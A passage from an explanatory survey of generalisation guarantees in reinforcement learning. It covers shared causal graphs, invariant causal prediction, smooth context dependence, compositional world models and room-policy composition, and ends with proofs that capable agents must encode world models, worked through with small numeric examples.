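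### The experiment with three simulated people

Mutti and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small synthetic example in which each environment is a person. The state consists of academic performance and weight, and the actions set exercise, sleep, study, vegetables and caffeine. Each of these seven features can be below average, average or above average.

In the shared model, sleep, study and vegetables raise academic performance, while exercise and vegetables reduce weight. Each person's model adds random noise to all 14 coefficients, including the seven that are zero in the shared model. The agent learned from three people, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

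With enough samples, the algorithm recovered the shared graph exactly. The L1 distance between the estimated and true shared models levelled off near 0.05, which Mutti and colleagues attribute to the three people not being perfectly even. The algorithm also estimated the best achievable return for an unseen person with a small error.

The result shows that the method can work well where the theorem is uninformative. Academic performance has four parents in the shared model: its own previous value, sleep, study and vegetables. Z is therefore 4, and for ten-step episodes the theorem's error term would be 2λ × 10³ × 2 × 3⁹, or about 79 million λ.

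The experiment is also an easy case for pairwise tests, because the effects add up and no feature switches another's effect on or off. It doesn't fully match the theory's definition of shared structure either. Noise makes every coefficient at least slightly different from zero, so strictly speaking, every person has all 14 arrows. The tests miss the seven weak ones because their effects fall below the detection threshold.

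### Using the shared structure as a starting point

According to Mutti and colleagues, only experience in the test environment can remove the remaining error. Their 2023 follow-up introduces C-PSRL, an algorithm that shows how shared structure can make that experience more useful. It starts from a partial causal graph, which could come from experts or from the arrows that several environments share. In each episode, it samples a full graph that contains the known arrows, samples transition probabilities for that graph, plans with the resulting model, acts, and uses the outcome to update the probabilities it assigns to graphs and transitions.

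The regret over K episodes is at most of order

(H^(5/2)·N^(1+Z/2)·d_Y + √(H·2^(d_X−η)))·√K,

leaving out logarithms. Here N is the number of values per feature, d_X the number of current state and action features, d_Y the number of state features, and η the number of parents known in advance for each state feature. The second term is the cost of not knowing the full graph. Each additional known parent divides it by √2. With nine current features and at most five parents, a state feature has 382 possible parent sets. If two parents are known, only 64 remain.

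C-PSRL evaluates whole sets of parents instead of single arrows, so the lamp should not pose the same problem. But its guarantee for the graph is weaker. Assuming that removing any true arrow would noticeably reduce the best achievable return, C-PSRL finds all the true arrows but may add false ones.

C-PSRL learned a good policy within 400 episodes on a five-by-five version of Taxi, a standard problem in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger. The same kind of algorithm without the graph was still making mistakes, and its rate of mistakes had not fallen. Both algorithms learned by practising in one environment, so these results don't extend the zero-shot guarantee.

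*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of samples needed once a factorisation is available. On the nine-square floor, one transition shows how both the row and the column change, so a learner can use it to estimate both factors. Under favourable conditions, the number of samples then grows with the size of the largest factor, here 9, instead of the factors' combined size of 18 or the full table's size of 81. The paper also covers factorisations that are only approximately correct. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, ignoring weak dependencies reduces the data needed but leaves an error in the solution. This trade-off resembles the λ term, although Lu and colleagues consider only one environment.

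Other work relaxes the requirement that the agent be given the right features. *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses language to identify reusable causal components and learns a world model from them. It proves that, under its assumptions, enough data would uniquely determine the components and their dynamics, which is a different kind of result from a limit on the agent's loss in every unseen environment. It also reports state-of-the-art results on unseen robot manipulation tasks.

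### Choosing the training environments

Diversity and evenness depend on the training environments, and Mutti and colleagues do not provide a way to choose those environments. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the related problem of choosing which context to train in next. Its method, MBTL, trains a separate policy in each chosen context and then uses the best available policy for every other context.

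MBTL uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to predict how well training would go in a new context. It assumes that a policy's return falls in proportion to the distance between its training context and the test context. It picks the training context with the largest predicted improvement across the family, giving some extra weight to uncertain predictions. In 2024 experiments on traffic and control problems, it needed up to 43 times fewer samples than standard training methods. According to *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a successor called SD-MBTL detects how policies generalise across the family, then switches to a suitable selection strategy.

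Cho and colleagues prove that MBTL's average regret per choice approaches zero. Regret here compares each choice of training context with the best next choice given the earlier ones, so low regret does not ensure the best overall set. Suppose contexts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a policy's return is 1 minus the distance from its training context. The best single context is 0.5. The best addition is then 1/6 or 5/6, which gives an average return of 0.833. Both choices have zero regret, but training at 0.25 and 0.75 would have averaged 0.875.

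MBTL also has a different goal. It looks for contexts whose policies transfer well, while the causal method needs diversity, which requires environments that lack the non-universal arrows. When oily floors are common, a typical one may be the best place to train a policy, but only a dry floor can show that oil is not part of the shared structure.

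## Guarantees from other kinds of shared structure

Some guarantees assume that environments have nearly identical transition models, while Strong Proximity requires them to share a near-optimal policy. Researchers have also proved guarantees for environments that look different but work identically, that change smoothly with a known variable, that follow the same local rules, or that consist of familiar rooms on a known map. These assumptions allow different kinds of variation between environments and fail in different ways.

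### The same hidden dynamics behind different appearances

Suppose the nine-square robot works on several floors that are identical except for the position of a lamp. Its sensors measure its row, its column and the brightness. If the robot trains only on floors where the lamp hangs over the goal, it may learn to head for the light, which fails on any floor where the lamp is elsewhere.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies families of this kind. In a block MDP, all environments share the same hidden states, transition model and reward function, and only the observations differ. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the two-door problem cannot arise, but the agent may still be unable to interpret what it sees. Training would not help if every new environment produced entirely new observations, so the paper concentrates on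 observations that combine relevant variables with irrelevant ones.

The agent then has to find out which variables are relevant. The method, based on an existing statistical technique called invariant causal prediction, works backwards from the reward:

1. Take the reward as the first target.
2. For each set of observed variables, fit a linear predictor of the target and test whether it works equally well in every training environment. Keep the variables that all the passing sets have in common.
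3. Make each of those variables a new target, and look for the current variables that predict its next value.
4. Continue until no new variables appear.

Brightness fails the test because its relationship to the reward changes from floor to floor. Step 3 is necessary because the agent's objective also includes later rewards. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future rewards also requires their velocities.

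The reward's ancestors are the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. Theorem 1 proves that they are enough to predict the reward and their own next values in every environment of the family. A policy based on them works equally well in all of these environments.

Finding the ancestors is harder than using them. With 20 variables, there are about a million sets to test for each target. The basic method also handles only linear relationships, so it cannot handle even the robot's reward, because being in the top right square depends on row and column jointly. The training environments must also differ in the right ways. If the brightness never changes during training, the data cannot show that it is irrelevant.

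The theorem also requires the environments to differ only in variables that are not ancestors of the reward, which can conflict with the test in step 2. If everything relevant behaves identically on every floor, and the robot gathers data in the same way, then rewards have the same distribution everywhere. A predictor that uses no variables then passes the test, so no variable appears in every passing set and the method keeps none. Starting the robot from different squares on different floors would avoid this.

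Even with the right variables, the agent's world model is only as good as its data. Theorem 2 limits the model's average prediction error in a test environment to

δ + 2L·W.

Here δ is the average error in the training environment, L caps how fast the next state can change with the current state, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the relevant states that the agent visits in the two environments. With δ = 0.02, L = 1 and W = 0.1, the limit is 0.22. Most of it comes from the agent visiting different states in the two environments, even though the dynamics are the same.

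The proof assumes that L also limits how steeply the learned model can change, but the theorem does not state this condition. Suppose that every state is a number that never changes, and that training visits only state 0. A model could be correct at 0 but predict 100 from state 0.01. If the test environment visits only 0.01, the formula with L = 1 gives an error limit of 0.02, but the actual error is 99.99. Adding the missing condition to the theorem would close this gap.

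Theorem 3 limits the error in a policy's value to

(J(R) + γL·J(D))/(1 − γ),

where J(R) and J(D) are the largest errors in the model's rewards and transitions, and L now limits how quickly the value changes between states. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the limit is 1.99 out of a possible 100. By the same argument as for the simulation lemma, planning with the model costs at most about twice that. But these are the largest errors over all observations, including those in unseen environments, so the agent cannot measure them in training.

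The guarantee also covers only one reward function. If the new goal is to find the lamp, brightness becomes relevant, but the robot has already discarded it.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with three variables. A linear predictor that used only the two selected variables made no error when they set the third to new values, while an ordinary linear predictor's error could grow without limit. For camera images, they trained a neural network whose representation was meant to leave out which environment an image came from. It predicted a simulated cheetah's movements against new background colours better than the alternatives, but Theorem 1 does not cover the neural network version.

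### Dynamics that change smoothly with a known variable

Slip rate affects what happens on a floor, so the robot can't ignore it. But if the robot knows the new floor's slip rate and how the transition probabilities depend on it, it can correct its model before arriving. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* develops this idea for an agent that trains in a single context, c₀. The agent observes the context and, for every training transition, also receives the rates at which the transition and the reward change with the context. These rates might come from a simulator's equations.

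For deterministic transitions, the agent predicts the next state in a new context c as

next state in c₀ + (rate of change with context) × (c − c₀),

and corrects the reward in a similar way. It then uses these predictions in the Bellman equation, the general form of the backward induction formula. Solving this "context-enhanced" equation gives values for contexts that the agent has never visited.

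Suppose that a push moves a crate 1/c metres, where c is the friction, and that the agent trains only at c = 1. At that friction the crate moves 1 metre, and the distance changes at a rate of −1 metre per unit of friction. Extrapolating linearly, the agent predicts 0.9 metres at c = 1.1, where the true distance is 0.909, and 0.8 metres at c = 1.2, where the true distance is 0.833. Doubling the change in friction makes the error almost four times as large. At c = 2, the agent predicts that the crate won't move, but it moves half a metre.

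The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, the error in values likewise grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context. The multiplier depends on how sharply the dynamics and rewards curve, how abruptly the policy changes its actions, and the discount factor. If the values are off by less than δ for every sufficiently smooth policy, a smooth policy within ε of optimal under the approximate equation is within 2δ + 2ε of optimal in the real environment. This holds provided some equally smooth policy is near-optimal there.

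The linear correction is exact for the nine-square floor, because the probability of moving is 1 minus the slip rate, a linear function of the slip rate. A robot trained at a slip rate of 0.1 could therefore plan perfectly for a rate of 0.5. The transition models of those two floors are 0.8 apart in L1 distance, so for H = 10 the simulation lemma gives a bound of 36 on the loss, which is more than the largest possible loss of 10. Smoothness can thus support a guarantee even when the models are too far apart for the simulation lemma to give a useful one. It doesn't help with a wall that is either present or absent, because the rate of change at c₀ doesn't show whether a wall appears in another context.

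The theorems also have a condition that limits them to short horizons. For deterministic transitions, the discount factor must satisfy

γ < 1/[(D + D₂·|c − c₀|)(1 + L(π))],

where D measures how strongly the next state responds to the current state, action and context, D₂ measures the curvature, and L(π) limits how quickly the policy's action changes with the state. If objects stay where they are unless something moves them, D is at least 1. With L(π) = 1, γ must then be below 0.5, which corresponds to a horizon of about two steps. The condition for random transitions is stricter still. If any two states lead to entirely different next states, γ must be below 0.25.

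Experiments from 2025 suggest that the approximation still works far beyond these limits. On a small grid where slipping can send the agent over a cliff, the researchers solved the exact and approximate equations with γ = 0.9. Near the training context, the error grew roughly as the square of the distance, as the theorem predicts for much smaller γ.

For larger problems, the method creates artificial training data by shifting the next state and reward of a recorded transition to a nearby context using the linear formula. This version works only with deterministic transitions. In most tests, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on real data from nearby contexts, and better than agents trained only at c₀. On a pendulum task, they did much better than both other groups when the target torque was above 0.6. With a simulated cheetah, both methods that used data for nearby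 contexts did nearly as well as in the training context for target speeds from 0 to 2, but above 2.6 the agent trained only at c₀ did best. In the cheetah test and a similar one with a simulated ant, the context changed the goal but not the dynamics, so these tests provide little evidence about changes in physics.

### Local rules that cover new combinations

Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a world model can predict the outcomes of new combinations of familiar states and actions. Each factor of the next state must depend on only a few inputs, and training must cover every combination of those inputs that is needed at test time.

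Suppose the state has five factors with ten values each, leaving out actions for simplicity. This gives 10⁵ = 100,000 possible states. But if each factor's next value depends on only two current factors, the rule, or mechanism, for that factor has 10 × 10 = 100 possible inputs, and the five mechanisms have 500 in total.

Each recorded transition covers one case for each of the five mechanisms. If each factor depends on itself and the next one, and the fifth depends on itself and the first, 100 well-chosen transitions can cover all 500 cases. About 920 transitions from random states would cover them with a probability of at least 95%. Transitions recorded from an expert may never cover them all, however many there are. For example, if the expert always keeps two factors equal, only 10 of the 100 cases appear for the mechanism that depends on both.

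Proposition 1 turns this coverage into a limit on the prediction error. If the learned mechanism for factor k is off by at most ε(k) on the inputs covered in training, the whole predicted state is off by at most

√(ε(1)² + ε(2)² + … + ε(K)²).

With five factors and an error of 0.01 in each, the total error is at most about 0.022. This limit holds because each mechanism receives only inputs from its training range, even though the whole state is new, and the total error is at most the square root of the sum of the squared separate errors.

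The proposition assumes that the learned model has already found the right inputs for each mechanism, which is the difficult part. When the expert keeps two factors equal, the data can't show which of them matters. Nam and colleagues describe the proposition as only a sufficient condition and leave the problem of identifying mechanisms open.

The proposition also covers only one step of prediction. A planner simulates many sequences of actions, including poor ones, and training has to cover the local inputs for all of them. Otherwise the planner may choose a bad plan because the model wrongly predicts a good result for it.

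Physical contact makes coverage much harder. The proposition allows different rules for different regimes, such as free movement, contact and grasping, as long as the model can identify which regime applies. While a robot drives freely, a nearby box's next position depends only on the box's current position. During a push, it may depend on the box's position and angle, the robot's position and the direction of the push. If each input can take ten values, this one mechanism has 10,000 cases, and expert records may contain few of them. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, errors grew far more on tasks involving contact than on tasks without it.

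### When even the local cases are new

If the effects of two inputs simply add up, the agent doesn't need to see all 100 cases of a mechanism. Let f(x, y) be the output for inputs x and y. An agent that has seen every x with one fixed value y₀, and every y with one fixed value x₀, can calculate all the other cases:

f(x, y) = f(x, y₀) + f(x₀, y) − f(x₀, y₀).

This takes 19 cases instead of 100, so the five mechanisms need 95 cases instead of 500.

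Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a more general result for functions of the form

C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂), …),

where each φ handles one component and C combines the results. They assume that C is known and that every value of each component appears in training. The training combinations must also vary enough to reveal what each component contributes. For example, if one shape in a picture can hide another, every pixel of the hidden shape must be visible in at least one training picture. Under these and some technical conditions, any model of this form that fits the training distribution exactly is also correct on every new combination.

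A 2023 paper tested this with pictures of two shapes, varying only one shape at a time in training. It measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on the kinds of combination it had trained on and −0.500 on all combinations. A network with the right structure scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two tests.

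*Human-made* structure of this kind can also help when a model has to find the objects in a picture itself.

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) considers decoders that draw each object separately and add the drawings together. It proves that such a decoder also draws unseen combinations correctly if it draws each object correctly in training and the objects do not affect one another's appearance. This result does not cover the part of the model that identifies objects in pictures, which Nam and colleagues point out may misidentify them in new combinations.

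Objects often do affect one another, and Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, study how much interaction a guarantee can tolerate. They classify interactions by order:

- With no interaction, two components affect different parts of the output.
- With first-order interaction, they affect the same part, but neither changes the other's effect. This is the additive case.
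- With second-order interaction, each can change the other's effect, but only at a constant rate, as in the product x·y.

They prove that a model can separate the components and handle new combinations if interactions between components stay within one of these levels and interactions inside each component are more complex. They expect the same to hold for higher orders but have not proved it. For two numerical inputs, a product term adds one unknown, so the agent needs 20 cases instead of 19.

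The lamp with the push-button switch shows why the order matters. If on counts as 1 and off as 0, an additive rule based on the other three cases predicts 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 when the lamp is on and the robot presses the button, but the correct answer is 0. Adding a product term fixes this, but the agent then has to see all four cases, so the rule doesn't reduce the number of cases it must observe.

These theorems concern pictures generated from hidden factors, and none of them bounds a policy's loss. The same algebra applies when the output is a next state, but Brady and colleagues assume smooth functions. A box that starts to move only when touched does not behave smoothly.

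### Learned room policies on a known map

An agent can also reuse whole policies. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, assume that the agent has a map of which rooms connect but doesn't know what happens inside them. In their example, a robot delivers a package in a warehouse with moving forklifts. Reinforcement learning produces policies for leaving a room in each direction without a collision, and a planner then chooses which direction to take out of each room.

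The planner needs the expected value of each room policy. A policy that leaves the room safely after j steps earns γ^j, and one that fails earns 0. If the robot takes three steps in one room and three in the next, the total is γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶, so the planner can multiply the rooms' expected values along a route. A route through two rooms with values of 0.9 and 0.8 has a value of 0.72, and a route through three rooms with values of 0.95 each has a value of about 0.86, so the planner chooses the three-room route.

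Delgrange and colleagues prove that this small planning problem gives the same values as the full environment with the same room policies. Its size depends on the map, not on the number of states inside the rooms. The planner must track which door the robot came in by, because a policy that is safe from one entrance may lead to a collision from another. The plan is the best for the available room policies, but better room policies might allow a better plan.

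When the target room or the map changes, the planner can compute a new route without further training, as long as the rooms resemble those in training. The goals are limited to reaching particular rooms safely, so this guarantee is narrower than one that covers every reward function.

In practice, the room values come from a learned, simplified model of each room. Let L(P) be the average total variation distance between the model's transitions and the real ones. The error in a room policy's value from the start of an episode is at most

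L(P) × (average episode length)/(1 − γ).

Another theorem extends the guarantee to the whole building. The extended guarantee also includes the model's error in predicting where the robot enters each room, and it requires training to cover all the states the combined controller will visit.

These limits were uninformative in the paper's own experiments. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies L(P) by at least 100. The measured upper limits on L(P) ranged from 0.32 to 0.78, so the limit on the value error was at least 32, although values lie between 0 and 1. This is partly because the paper estimates L(P) as 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to what happened, which stays above zero for any random environment. For a robot that slips 10% of the time, even a perfect model scores 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18.

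The experiments still show that room policies can be reused to some extent. Delgrange and colleagues trained four policies, one per direction, in a grid world with nine rooms and 11 moving adversaries. The combined controller reached the target in 55% of runs when the agent had one life and 70% with three. Using the same policies in 25 rooms with 23 adversaries, it succeeded in 49% of runs with three lives and 57% with five. In 49 rooms with 47 adversaries, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with seven lives.

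Longer routes explain some of this decline. If the robot gets through each room 90% of the time, it completes a five-room route 59% of the time and a 13-room route 25%. More adversaries also make each room harder. On a map for the video game Doom that always had eight rooms, success fell from 89% with eight initial adversaries to 39% with 20.

The learned models predicted values well in Doom, where the prediction with eight adversaries was 0.242 and the measured value was 0.234. In the nine-room grid world with three lives, the prediction was 0.434 but the measured value was 0.010. One possible reason is that adversaries moved between rooms, whereas the theory assumes the agent's situation on entering a room depends only on which door it used.

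The four assumptions also differ in what the agent has to know about the test environment:

| Assumption | Shared part | Information needed at test time | Prediction or planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hidden dynamics | Hidden states, transitions and one reward function | The current observation | Both, for that reward function |
| Smooth change with context | The way transitions and rewards vary around the training context | The value of the context | Both, near the training context |
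| Local mechanisms | The rule for each factor of the next state | The current factors and the regime | Prediction, one step ahead |
| Known map | Room dynamics and room policies | The map and the target room | Both, for reaching rooms safely |

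## Proofs that broadly capable agents must encode a model of their environment

The guarantees so far assume something about the environments and conclude that an agent can do well in them. A proof can instead assume that an agent does well on many tasks and derive what it must have learned. If that always includes a world model, then any training method that produces such an agent must also produce, in some form, a model of its environment.

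Researchers disagreed about whether capable agents need a model of their environment long before they had proofs. A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby became known for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that an agent can act intelligently without representing it internally.

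### Coping with changes the agent knows about

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment made up of variables, some of which affect others. The agent sees some of the variables. Its reward depends on the decision and on the variables, and the reward function never changes.

A shift changes one or more variables, for example by fixing a variable at one value, adding a constant to it, or swapping "on" and "off". The change to a variable can't depend on the values of the others, so one can describe the shift without knowing what causes what. Shifts also include mixtures, in which each of several changes happens with a given probability, and hiding some of the agent's inputs. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise afterwards. Richens and Everitt defend the assumption that the agent knows the shift by noting that an agent that copes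 without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information. Anything necessary when the agent is told is therefore also necessary when it isn't.

A small example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose a robot must choose tyres for a wet or a dry floor before it sees the floor, and earns 1 if they match. The robot knows the floor is wet with probability 0.8, but an observer doesn't. The observer tells the robot that someone will dry the floor with probability q, which makes the probability of a wet floor 0.8(1 − q). An optimal robot switches to dry tyres when this falls to 1/2, at q = 0.375. From this value of q, the observer calculates the original probability as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

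The same test can reveal causes. If a leaking pipe wets the floor, turning off the pipe changes the value of q at which the robot switches. Turning off a warning light that responds to water does not change that value, even if the light predicts a wet floor well.

Theorem 1 generalises this idea. In almost all environments of this kind, the optimal policies for every mixture of local changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the reward, including those the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the reward but not its average. The theorem also requires the best decision to depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.

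Theorem 2 covers agents that are slightly worse than optimal. When the agent's sub-optimality is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal connections. If the tyre robot can fall up to 0.1 short of the best expected reward, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Theorem 3 is the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find a good policy after any of these shifts.

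"Causal" here refers to what would happen if someone intervened, but in the method for learning a shared causal model from several environments, it meant that an arrow was present in every environment.

The theorems also imply a limit on what training can achieve. Passive records of wet floors and warning lights are usually consistent with either one causing the other. If the training data don't show which causes which, no learning method can guarantee good decisions under every distribution shift, because such decisions would reveal the direction of causation.

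The agent must handle changes to every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove it. Their theorems also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which excludes the nine-square robot and most other Markov decision processes. They expected that this restriction could be removed, and Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved a version for agents whose actions change their environment (*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, 2025).

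### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes environments with a pit that the agent can't leave. The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

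A sub-goal is a set of states, or of states paired with actions, that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals in a fixed order, or several such sequences joined by "or". The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. With δ = 0.1, if the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time, this one must succeed at least 54% of the time.

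The proof uses goals that amount to a choice between two bets. On the nine-square floor with a slip rate of 0.1, suppose an observer wants to know how often the robot succeeds in moving up from the bottom left square. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Press "up" now. Then, in ten attempts to move up from the bottom left square, succeed at most k times.
- Press "down" now. Then, in ten such attempts, succeed more than k times.

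After each attempt, the robot has to return to the bottom left square and press "up" again. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its only real decision is the first action, which commits it to one of the bets.

The number of successes follows a binomial distribution. For k = 8, the first bet wins with probability 0.26 and the second with probability 0.74, so an optimal robot presses "down". For k = 9, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it presses "up". The observer raises k from 0, sees the robot switch at k = 9, and estimates the success rate as 9/10.

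Even a poor agent's choices reveal a lot about its environment. With a failure rate of 0.7, the robot may choose a bet that is only 30% as likely to win as the better one. It could then switch bets at k = 8, 9 or 10, but not earlier, because at k = 7 the first bet wins only 7% of the time. The observer's estimate is still within 0.1 of the truth.

In general, let p be the true probability of the transition and m the number of attempts. A standard inequality limits how far the switching point can be from the expected number of successes, mp. Dividing by m gives an error of at most √(p(1 − p)/(m(1 − δ))). Each attempt contributes two sub-goals, one for returning to the square and pressing "up" and one for the outcome, and the first action contributes another. The depth is therefore n = 2m + 1, and the bound becomes

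√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

This is Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state lets the observer recover the whole transition model from the policy alone, without seeing inside the agent or knowing how it was trained.

### How accurate the recovered model is

For p = 0.5, a goal depth of n = 101 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075. Reducing the failure rate to zero lowers the bound only to 0.071. Raising the failure rate to 0.9 increases it to 0.22, but at depth 901 the bound for the same failure rate is again 0.075. An agent that usually fails at very deep goals, but succeeds at a tenth of them, must therefore still encode an accurate model.

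The error bound can be too loose to guarantee that a model includes rare events. Suppose an action has a 0.005 chance of dropping the robot into a hole. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.011, about twice the true probability, so a model that gives the fall zero probability still satisfies the bound. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents of limited depth or competence need not learn low-probability transitions.

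The simulation lemma bounds how much reward someone planning with the extracted model could lose to such errors. For p = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of moving can be off by 0.045, which makes the L1 error about 0.09. Over ten steps, the lemma then allows a loss of about 4 out of a possible 10. To reduce the allowed loss to 0.1 with the same failure rate, the agent would have to be competent on goals with about 162,000 sub-goals. The bounds on the model's error and on the lost reward are both worst cases, so an extracted model may do much better.

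Agents that pursue only one-step goals need no model of their environment. Theorem 2 concerns an agent that always picks the action most likely to reach a given set of states at the next step. This requires knowing which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. A robot that presses "up" to reach the square above would make the same choice whether "up" succeeded with probability 0.9 or 0.2, as long as no other action worked better. The proof uses environments where all actions have identical effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the policy is compatible with every value of the transition probability.

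### Long goals that need no model

The two theorems leave out the ordinary task of eventually reaching one distant room. This goal has a depth of 1, which is too shallow for the first theorem to give a useful bound, but it isn't a next-step goal either. The task requires almost no knowledge. Since the robot can get from any square to any other, moving at random will eventually take it to the room with probability 1. A fixed list of moves would also work if it kept repeating every short combination of moves.

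Adding more rooms doesn't force the robot to learn any transition probabilities. Visiting a hundred rooms in a set order is a goal of depth 100, but if there is no deadline, random movement still succeeds with probability 1, so the robot's failure rate is 0. In the proof, the agent must encode probabilities because the goals require particular outcomes at the next step. An unwanted outcome therefore counts against the chosen bet, and the agent can't try again.

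The theorem still holds, because it assumes competence on all goals up to the given depth, including the bets. Success at long tasks is therefore not enough to apply it. The theorem's goals also have no deadline and do not reward speed, unlike most tasks elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

Richens and colleagues describe the bets as simple either-or navigation tasks, and point out that the proof needs only about n of them rather than every goal of depth n. They expect other sets of tasks to work too, and leave the search for simple ones to future work. The bets are easy to describe but cumbersome to write in the formal language of goals. With 50 attempts, the full goal joins all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible sequences of successes and failures with "or".

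### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

For agents with 500 steps of experience, the recovered probabilities had an average error of 0.171 at a goal depth of 10 and 0.155 at a depth of 600. With 10,000 steps, the errors were 0.066 and 0.031. Increasing the goal depth beyond about 100 made little difference to the error, probably because most of what remained was in what the agents had learned.

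Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no useful bound. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average, which suggests the worst-case assumption is stricter than necessary.

However, these agents were model-based, and each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that someone can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents trained without an explicit model contain one. For such agents, the support comes from the theorem, which applies only if they are competent enough.

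### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that a model can still be recovered from an agent that sometimes acts at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The recovered model is less accurate, because the proof relies on a clear switch from one bet to the other. At δ = 1/2, the argument fails because the agent can choose between the bets by tossing a coin. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so the agent succeeds half the time. That is at least half of the best possible success rate for every k, yet the agent's choices give no information about p.

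Below that limit, the agent must favour the better bet whenever the difference between the two bets is large enough. The observer looks for the value of k at which the agent's preference changes. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error is at most about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that don't see their true state, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. The proof works even if the agent sees nothing. Suppose the nine-square robot is blindfolded and moves at random. Sooner or later it will press "up" in the bottom left square, and each time it does counts as one attempt. After its first action, random movement is as good as any other strategy, so the robot only needs to choose the better bet. To choose well for every k, it has to encode the success rate of 0.9.

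Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that it depends on defining goals by the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If goals referred only to what the robot observes, a blindfolded robot could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because random movement would no longer be optimal.

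The proof establishes what a competent agent must encode, but not that any training process could produce one. In the example, a robot that has always worn a blindfold gets no information about the success rate, so it cannot become competent at these bets unless someone tells it the answer.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for average performance over a distribution of tasks, a weaker requirement than success on every goal. The results also cover agents with stochastic policies. When the agent observes the full state, low average regret is enough to recover an approximate transition model. When part of the state is hidden, low average regret requires a memory that works like a set of beliefs about the hidden part.

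### Streaks instead of counts

Cifuentes replaces the long lists of alternatives in these bets with goals that join only two sequences, such as succeeding on r attempts in a row or failing on s attempts in a row. The highest achievable probabilities of the two sequences are p^r and (1 − p)^s, and the agent's first action shows which it treats as larger.

On the nine-square floor, the observer could ask the robot to choose between moving up successfully r times in a row and slipping once on a single attempt. The probabilities are 0.9^r and 0.1. An optimal robot chooses the streak up to r = 21 and the slip from r = 22, so the observer can infer that p, the probability that a move up succeeds, lies between about 0.897 and 0.901. These goals have a depth of at most 45. Counting successes at the same depth allows 22 attempts, which gives estimates of p in steps of about 0.045.

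The comparison is less favourable for other values of p, but Cifuentes proves that the error always shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/n for deterministic agents with δ below 1/2. The general bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks as 1/√n, although their analysis already gave a rate of 1/n for optimal agents. The number of goals needed for each transition grows only in proportion to n. Richens and colleagues tested agents on goals of almost the same form, so Cifuentes's theorem brings the theory closer to their experiments.

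### Certifying one transition at a time

Real agents are usually good at some things and bad at others. A single failure rate for all goals hides this, because one weakness can push the rate close to 1. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses each transition separately.

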